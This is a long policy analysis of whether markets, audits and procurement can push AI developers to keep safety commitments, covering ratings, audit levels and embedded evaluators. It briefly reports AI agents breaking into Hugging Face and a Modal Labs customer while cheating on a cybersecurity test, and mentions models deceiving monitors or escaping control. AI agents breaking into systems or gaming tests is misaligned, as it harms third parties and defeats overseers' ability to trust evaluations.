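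Other studies do find a penalty. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) cites an IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), which found that foreign direct investment fell after grey-listing, though the effect varied a lot between countries. It also cites a study of payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments.

Lagarda and Verastegui use two methods in a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank. They estimate how far financial flows departed from their expected path in the quarters around a listing, using machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for, and find that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also test for a sudden change on the date of the listing itself, and find a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. The falls were concentrated in emerging and developing economies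 and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after coming off the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

These results can be reconciled because Lagarda and Verastegui measured inflows around the time of the listing, while Case-Ruchala and Nance looked for a systematic effect that could last several years. A moderate fall in inflows could show up in the first test and go undetected in the second. Grey-listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, but the evidence doesn't support a large and reliable penalty for every country on the list.

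### Why a feared penalty can work anyway

Governments behave as if the penalty were large. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting was like a gun to the head. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the belief in this penalty a "rational myth". The lists come from a technical process that seems designed to cause financial harm, so governments assume the lists do cause harm and change their laws.

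A finance minister can only estimate what being listed as non-compliant would cost the country. If the minister expects foreign banks to withdraw a fifth of their money, an expensive reform may look worthwhile, even if the banks would really withdraw only 2%. A country that reforms in time to avoid the list never learns how much they would have withdrawn. Such reforms also make the penalty harder to measure, because if the countries with most to lose reform early, the ones that end up on the list may be those that banks were least likely to punish.

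But fear may not change much in practice. In field experiments, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and approached banks with requests that should have raised suspicions of money laundering. Mentioning FATF and its rules did not significantly change how the banks responded. The lists may therefore have changed the law more than they changed how banks treat people who try to open accounts.

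A myth like this would probably be harder to sustain among AI developers, because a developer can see within months whether a rival lost customers after breaking a safety commitment. If the rival didn't, the developer has less reason to fear losing customers by breaking its own.

### When does it pay to comply?

The Forum's conditions can be turned into a simple test of whether market pressure gives a firm enough reason to comply:

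$$C < p \times \Pi \times w$$

Here $C$ is the yearly cost of complying, $p$ is the chance that outsiders see a breach, $\Pi$ is the yearly profit from parties who care about the standard, and $w$ is the share of that profit they withdraw when they see a breach. Parties care only if they know the standard and think it is relevant, so the first two conditions determine $\Pi$. Information determines $p$, and willingness to act determines $w$.

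Suppose an AI developer makes 10 billion a year in profit, and 40% of it comes from customers who care about a safety standard, so $\Pi$ is 4 billion. Complying with the standard would cost 200 million a year. There is a 25% chance that customers would notice a breach, and those who care would then withdraw 5% of their business. The expected loss is 0.25 × 4 billion × 0.05 = 50 million, so ignoring the standard saves the developer an expected 150 million. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows what happens if customers are more likely to notice a breach or withdraw more of their business.

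| Chance of being seen | Share withdrawn | Expected loss | Does it exceed the 200 million cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 50 million | No |
| 25% | 10% | 100 million | No |
| 100% | 5% | 200 million | No, it only equals it |
| 100% | 10% | 400 million | Yes |

In this example, neither perfect detection nor doubling the withdrawal is enough alone. Lasting losses would help, but even if customers who left stayed away for three years, the expected loss in the first row would rise only to about 150 million, which is still too little.

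The firm acts on the penalty it expects, so the same formula applies even when that expectation is wrong. If the developer's managers think that customers would withdraw 25% of their business, when the true figure is 5%, they expect to lose 250 million and will pay the 200 million to comply. Once they learn the true figure, they have a financial reason to stop complying.

The formula also shows that mock compliance can become more attractive when customers punish non-compliance more heavily. Suppose the developer could spend 10 million on documents that make it look compliant, cutting the chance that its non-compliance is noticed from 25% to 5%. If customers would withdraw 5% of their business, the expected loss falls from 50 million to 10 million, and the developer gains 30 million after paying for the documents. If they would withdraw 10%, the expected loss falls from 100 million to 20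 million, and the gain rises to 70 million. In both cases the documents are far cheaper than the 200 million needed for real compliance. A bigger penalty therefore does little for safety unless outsiders can tell real compliance from mock compliance, which for AI developers depends on the quality of the available audits and ratings.

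## Can outsiders tell which AI developers follow safety standards?

A company choosing an AI developer, or an insurer deciding whether to cover one, can read a lot about developers' safety practices. Governments publish the names of developers that signed their commitments. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it, and some also publish longer risk reports. The non-profit SaferAI rates developers' safety frameworks, and seven experts grade nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A few developers also show outside assessors material that the public can't see.

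| Signal | What it tells an outsider | What it leaves open | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of signatories | The developer made a promise | Whether it kept the promise | Mostly governments |
| System card or risk report | What the developer reports having tested and found | Whether it left out a bad result | The developer |
| AI Safety Index | How experts judge a company's practices | How safely a particular model behaves in use | The Future of Life Institute |
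| SaferAI rating | How good the published safety framework is | Whether the developer follows it | SaferAI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a system for managing AI | Whether its models are safe | The certified organisation |
| Outside assessment with private access | What the assessors found in the material they saw | Anything outside the agreed scope | The developer, or the assessor's donors |

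In the Financial Stability Forum's surveys, investors liked yes-or-no signals. For AI developers, the only such signals are the signatory lists and the ISO certificate, and neither shows how dangerous a model is.

### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI companies kept eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety.

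The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the original wording. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

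OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points.

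These scores measure what companies published, so a developer with excellent but secret security would get no points for it. Wang and colleagues recognise that some secrecy about security is sensible. The scoring was sometimes generous. A company that made only text models automatically got all four points for watermarking audio and images, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

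All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. So commercial pressure already leads developers to publish information, but mostly the kind that helps them sell their products.

Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute reports that the first four have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it. An insurer that relied on the 2024 scores could easily have missed these changes.

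### Do the ratings agree?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence for its latest index until 3 June 2026. It organised this evidence, which came from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, into 37 indicators. Experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

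Only four developers appear in both the White House study and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's scorecard shows how their grades have changed since the previous edition.

| Developer | White House study (evidence to December 2024) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | C+ |
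| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D | D+ |

The companies rank in nearly the same order in both assessments, with OpenAI and Anthropic swapping first place, but their scores differ greatly. Meta got two-thirds of the available points from Wang and colleagues and a D+ from the institute. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had done what they promised, while the institute's experts asked whether what they did was good enough. For example, the institute gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, but no company had promised the White House a better plan.

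The two assessments' agreement on the order of developers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on what developers publish. A company that writes a lot about safety tends to do well in both. In the index, the three leading companies got their best or joint-best grades for sharing information. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C+ reflects a consensus or an average of an A and a D.

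A buyer could still use the ratings to spot the worst performers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in July 2026. But a buyer choosing among the leaders would learn little from a difference of half a grade. The scores also don't certify how safely individual models perform, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information will never be enough to show whether developers follow safety standards, because they have good reasons to keep some information secret. It proposes that independent auditors examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Each audit would state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know how much to trust it.

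| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
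| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their inner workings, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware, and sites that several teams inspect at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

By January 2026, the best assessments had reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommended that level as the minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. The estimated costs are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so the harder problem is probably getting them to open their records.

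At the higher levels, auditors would examine the whole company, because an audit of only its best-known product could correctly find that product well controlled but miss a riskier model that only staff use. OpenAI's agents showed this risk in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells monitoring software and wants to work inside the developers, but the timing supports it.

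Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to face some demand for audits from customers, who could all rely on one audit instead of each testing the model themselves. A customer could also use the audit in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Insurers might offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

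But they doubt that this demand would be enough, because some developers sell little or nothing to businesses and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. They therefore want governments to make audits a condition of some purchases, and they see a case for requiring audits by law. If demand grew too quickly, it could also produce many bad audits, since by their estimate only a few hundred people at specialised organisations work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI.

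### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to go easy on it. Credit ratings are a precedent, since bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. Moody's, which had recognized that Indonesian banks' capital ratios were misleading, later gave its top rating to many American mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. A few banks created most of those securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. AI auditors would also compete for only a few big clients.

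Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead of the developer. They like insurers for this role because an insurer loses money if the auditor underestimates a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, so they don't recommend one for ordinary audits. For AAL-3, they say someone other than the developer must pay.

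Refusing fees removes only part of an assessor's conflict of interest. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that publishes something embarrassing about a developer may find it harder to get access to that developer's next model.

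Other assessors have closer commercial ties to the developers they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

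### Audit laws and the White House accord

Laws could settle some of these terms. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California legislators introduced two bills in 2025. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state, which would help buyers identify a qualified auditor but would not give that auditor access to anything. Under SB 813, state-approved private bodies would certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits.

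Legal protection for certified developers would be a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive. If a certifier missed a problem, the people harmed might find it harder to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off.

The EU Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators examine their most capable models, if they can find qualified ones. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

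In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and two companies can both claim to honour it while giving their evaluators very different access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

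Anthropic promised in September to bring evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff from the evaluator METR had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

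METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there without an invitation.

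OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names the company's first four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

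Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results. Following this approach, Apollo's assessment will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. A buyer could use the results more easily than a long description of a company's practices. But this approach requires developers to make precise claims, and their safety frameworks are often vague.

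Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can choose which staff the Apollo team speaks to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Critics in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* say that if other employees approach the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

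Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may be meeting its commitments under the accord while breaking Altman's stronger promise. He also welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Both judgements seem fair. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives readers at least a hint of what is missing.

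### What have evaluators published so far?

Evaluators have published tests of individual models for years. METR's earliest listed report, from March 2023, covered GPT-4 and Claude. That report and many later ones involved cooperation with OpenAI or Anthropic. METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, so it had no inside information about them.

Until recently, developers had a lot of control over what readers of outside assessments saw. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated OpenAI on site, but for only six days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

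From 21 July to 11 August, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test how it monitors its agents, and they found several weaknesses. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but the researchers had not checked this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it delays when buyers learn of the problem.

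The most revealing publication so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the few categories it had described in October.

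This time METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. This improves on the summer's arrangement with OpenAI, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. The assessment also covered only one source of risk, so it doesn't show buyers whether Anthropic followed the rest of its safety policy. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027, so a customer signing a contract in December 2026 will have to decide without Apollo's findings.

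## Can corporate customers penalise AI developers?

Companies that buy AI could penalise a developer that ignored a safety standard by refusing to sign a contract, negotiating its terms, or taking their business elsewhere. But buyers mostly use their bargaining power to protect themselves from wrong answers, leaked data and lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to work on some kinds of safety, but much less reason to prevent harm to anyone other than their customers.

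### How a company buys AI

A typical purchase goes through five stages, and a safety standard could enter at each of them.

| Stage | What the buyer does | Where a safety standard could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Asks how the supplier protects data and tests its product | Questions about the developer's safety framework and recent incidents |
| Certificates | Asks for proof of outside checks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A request for an independent audit of the developer's safety practices |
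| Contract terms | Agrees what the supplier must deliver and report | A promise to follow a named version of the safety framework and to report breaches |
| Indemnities and liability caps | Agrees who pays if something goes wrong | A higher cap, or a right to cancel, if the developer breaks that promise |
| Renewal | Stays, renegotiates or leaves | A new check on whether the developer kept its promises |

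Questionnaires often produce little that a buyer can verify. *Third party AI assurance evidence*, a guide for buyers by the consultancy RockCyber, describes suppliers sending back a policy document, a model card (much like a system card) and a statement that they take AI safety seriously.

Buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them, according to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026). The report draws on a half-day workshop about how organisations buy AI, which the British trade association held in March 2026 with suppliers, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. Participants thought suppliers disclosed too little, and that buyers lacked the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. These are impressions from one workshop, but they fit a survey by the procurement firm ProcureAbility, in which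 54% of procurement and IT teams did not work together on AI governance (BriefGlance, *AI's Governance Gap*, 2026). The people negotiating the contract may therefore never ask the colleagues who could interpret the safety documents.

Lewis Silkin's *Global Legal Insights new chapter on AI procurement is now out* (2026) advises buyers to settle contractual protections before committing to a product. Procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. But a safety promise is hard to write because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A buyer who relied on last year's audit might be using a model that the audit didn't cover.

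A liability cap limits how much one side of a contract can owe the other. If a company pays 2 million a year for a chatbot and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the company can recover at most 2 million, even if the chatbot's errors cost it 5 million. Buyers can sometimes get much better terms. Tomei and colleagues say that, to keep up their sales, AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses or legal claims without a cap. But techUK found that liability remained almost entirely unresolved, so buyers can't count on such terms for every kind of loss.

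Some AI bypasses all five stages. According to techUK, suppliers regularly switch on AI features in software a company already uses, sometimes without the company's knowledge and often without a contract term covering them.

### Which risks do buyers care about?

Brundage and colleagues divide the risks that an auditor should examine into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A corporate buyer has most to lose from unintended behaviour and weak security. If a model writes faulty code or a thief steals customer records from the developer, the buyer loses money and may lose customers.

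Corporate customers have less direct reason to penalise a developer for severe misuse by others. A bank that uses a model to summarise loan applications loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to help build a biological weapon. The bank might even prefer weaker safeguards if the existing ones sometimes block its legitimate work.

Loss of control falls somewhere in between. A company that gives an AI agent access to its network has good reason to want the agent to stay within its instructions. But it has less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could escape from the developer's computers, because an escape would probably harm others first.

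Some safety measures protect both corporate customers and the public. Strong information security, for example, protects both customer data and dangerous models from theft. Companies that demand such measures for their own protection could therefore also reduce severe risks to the public.

### A model of safety investment

A developer may invest in safety even if accidents cost it nothing directly, because customers will pay more for a model that saves them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much a developer would invest for this reason. He imagines one provider selling access to a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives its customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or a fine.

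Each customer's profit is

$$\Pi_i = \text{sales} - \text{production costs} - \text{accident costs} - \text{access fee} - \text{own safety investment}$$

and the provider's profit is

$$\Pi_p = \text{all access fees} - \text{cost of running the model} - \text{provider's safety investment}$$

Accidents appear only in the first equation, so the provider feels them through the fees that customers are willing to pay. Both sides can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. A customer's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

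$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ sets how much imperfect training adds. The customer collects $k$ pieces of data and the provider collects $n$. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data is less useful for the customer's particular task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. If $a$ is 5, $b$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the total cost is 5.50 with 4 effective units of data and 5.25 with 16, so four times the data halves the accident cost from 0.50 to 0.25.

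Each customer has a target for the total amount of safety data, and makes up whatever the provider hasn't supplied:

$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The target $k_m$ rises with $A$, which measures how much profit the customer loses when its costs go up, and falls with $\lambda$, the price of collecting data. If the target is 10 and the provider supplies the equivalent of 6, the customer adds 4. If the provider supplies 12, the customer adds nothing.

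The provider invests in safety before it negotiates fees, so it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety work would cost the provider 15 million and save each of 20 customers 1 million. If the provider can claim half of the total 20 million in savings through higher fees, it earns 10 million, which is less than the work costs, so it won't do the work. The customers would be willing to pay for it jointly, but each one negotiates alone. The provider invests even less when customers pay by the token (a small piece of text) than when they pay a subscription. Anthropic's revenue is largely based on consumption, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

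Competition among customers has the opposite effect. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so it invests more than would be best for the agencies' combined profits. With five agencies selling moderately similar trips ($\gamma = 0.5$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), an agency's own gain from lower costs in Tsoy's formulas is about 2.3 times the industry's gain, because its rivals lose profits. But competition also squeezes profits overall, which can reduce total investment, so more competition doesn't always bring more safety.

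Changing who is liable may achieve less than buyers hope. If a regulator moved existing liability from customers to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost, and safety investment would stay the same. An indemnity could have a similar effect, because the buyer would pay for it through a higher price.

Tsoy's model contains no data on actual companies, and it assumes that customers can see how much the provider has invested, which real buyers mostly can't. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and models only frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer with more training. The model can therefore explain why a developer would stop a chatbot from insulting customers, but it can't show whether the developer would spend enough to prevent a rare disaster.

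### Did customers react to the 2026 break-ins?

Break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 gave customers something to react to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and also compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its own models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus cites the recent incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can produce unintended results.

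That prospectus, which Anthropic filed in October and updated in November, gives the best evidence of what customers did next. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that revenue rose by nearly half, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, though such quarterly figures are normally unaudited. Much of customers' spending depends on how much they use the models, so they could have cut it quickly, but overall spending grew.

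Anthropic's growth did slow sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), but there are more ordinary explanations than the break-ins. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz points to users' dislike of several Claude models, problems over data retention, an impressive new model from OpenAI, and possibly a seasonal dip. He thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter. If so, customers weren't leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in large numbers, even though OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. This is one commentator's judgement, and because both companies had incidents, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either company's.

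The prospectus also reports more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. This count is a poor measure of departures after July, because it would still include a customer that spent $500,000 by the end of that month and then left.

Net revenue retention has a similar weakness, because increased spending by the remaining customers can hide departures. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, including those who have left. Anthropic's figure was about 900%, which means that a group that once spent $100 now spends roughly $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the $100 came from 100 customers spending $1 each, ten could have left in protest and the total would still have reached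 $900 if the other 90 had each increased their spending to $10.

The break-ins may still have cost Anthropic money even though its revenue rose. If third-quarter revenue would have reached $18 billion without them, for example, then customers withheld about $1 billion, or nearly 6%, and the accounts would still show 47% growth. Some customers may also have stayed in return for better terms, which companies rarely announce. Measuring the effect would require comparing individual customers' use of rival models before and after the disclosures, and that information is mostly private.

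So the published figures rule out a mass departure of customers from Anthropic, but not a moderate penalty. They also don't show whether customers influenced the company's conduct. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, but doesn't attribute the delay to customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results. This shows that its lawyers considered the possibility, but companies going public commonly list a great many risks, as an expert on share offerings points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

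### How much power do buyers have?

Buyers have the most power when several suppliers offer similar models and switching is easy. But few developers make the most capable models, and a buyer that needs the best one may have only two or three to choose from. If all of those developers have had safety incidents, switching between them achieves little.

Competition between suppliers may help buyers more on price than on safety. When Tsoy extends his model to several providers, customers pay lower fees but safety investment doesn't change. Having an alternative supplier strengthens each customer's bargaining position, but doesn't change how much an extra piece of safety data saves that customer. Competition would increase safety investment only if customers chose suppliers partly on safety.

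Switching may also be getting harder. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's customers above the $100,000 mark used both its platform for building software and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A company that has built products on Claude and trained its staff to use Anthropic's applications has more to replace.

A single buyer hardly matters to a developer as large as Anthropic, which had revenue of about $35 billion in the 12 months to September. A customer spending $10 million a year accounts for about 0.03% of that. But around 250 customers spent at least that much, together bringing in at least $2.5 billion, or 7% of the total. Anthropic would find it difficult to ignore a demand shared by all of them.

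Shared purchasing standards could turn separate customers into that kind of group. They would also help with the problem in Tsoy's model, where customers negotiate separately even though they would benefit from paying for more safety together. Participants in techUK's workshop saw progress towards a minimum set of checks that any organisation could use, and towards certificates for individual products. If large buyers adopted the same checks, a developer that failed them would lose many contracts at once.

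There is some evidence that safety wins customers. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-first company and has grown very fast, but customers may simply like its models. Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter suggests that customers quickly notice when they don't like them. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, organisations that use AI say they need independent assurance they can point to. But Fathom campaigns for such assurance, and saying that you need an audit is easier than paying for one or rejecting a supplier that hasn't had one.

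The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, found that few organisations seek outside assurance. Its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that demand is lower than the value of assurance would justify, and that regulation, liability or market expectations drive it. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarises why demand has stalled. Regulators haven't made their expectations clear, many organisations don't know what assurance can offer or understand the newer risks, and some worry about exposing confidential systems to outsiders.

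The checks that organisations buy mostly happen before they start using a system. Pratt reports that monitoring a system in use is the service they request least. But an agent that behaved well in a test may still go wrong months later, and a buyer who doesn't monitor its agents is less likely to have evidence of a breach when the contract comes up for renewal.

At a workshop that the Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt attributes the low demand largely to a lack of market incentives. When organisers asked which actions would most increase demand, 46% of the 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of how organisations use AI and systems for reporting incidents. Many people at such an event have a professional interest in selling or promoting assurance,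 and even they were not counting on corporate customers to demand it unprompted.

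## Can governments enforce safety standards through what they buy?

Unlike a bank or a travel agency, a government has to deal with the consequences if someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, even a model it never bought. This gives it an extra reason to care about AI safety, and it is also a very large customer. But so far, governments have mostly used their purchasing rules to get AI that is cheap, secure and useful to them. In the most prominent dispute of 2026, the American government penalised a developer for keeping a safety restriction.

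### How public buying differs

A company can drop a supplier for almost any reason, but a public authority usually has to publish its requirements, apply them equally to every bidder, and defend its decision if a losing bidder challenges it. The EU's 2014 procurement directive also requires conditions to be linked to the subject of the contract, which rules out demands about a bidder's general corporate policy. American law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require.

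These limits make it hard for governments to require frontier safety when they buy AI. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes can ask how often the summaries are wrong. But it would struggle to justify rejecting a bidder for having a weak plan to stop its next model from helping terrorists, because that plan has little to do with the service the hospital is buying.

Governments can get around this by setting a standard for a whole class of contracts. The US Defense Department has done so for cybersecurity. As Tomei and colleagues describe, its suppliers must meet one of three levels of security, depending on the information they handle, and the department requires verification. But the cost of complying can keep smaller firms out.

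Public bodies often buy through framework contracts, in which a central agency agrees terms once and many offices order under them. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the American government, agreed a deal with Anthropic covering all three branches for a nominal $1. A safety condition in such a contract would cover many users at once, whereas private customers mostly negotiate alone.

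But the officials who write the conditions work for individual departments. A health ministry may want a cautious model, while a defence ministry may want one that refuses as little as possible.

### NASA and the Apollo programme

Tomei and colleagues use NASA's Apollo programme as their example of a buyer improving an industry. NASA demanded high reliability and safety from its contractors, and advances in electronics, software and materials later spread to civilian products. Their brief account attributes NASA's requirements to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which did not take effect until 1984. During Apollo, NASA wrote its own quality standards into contracts, including a 1962 set of requirements for how makers of space hardware should inspect, test and document their work.

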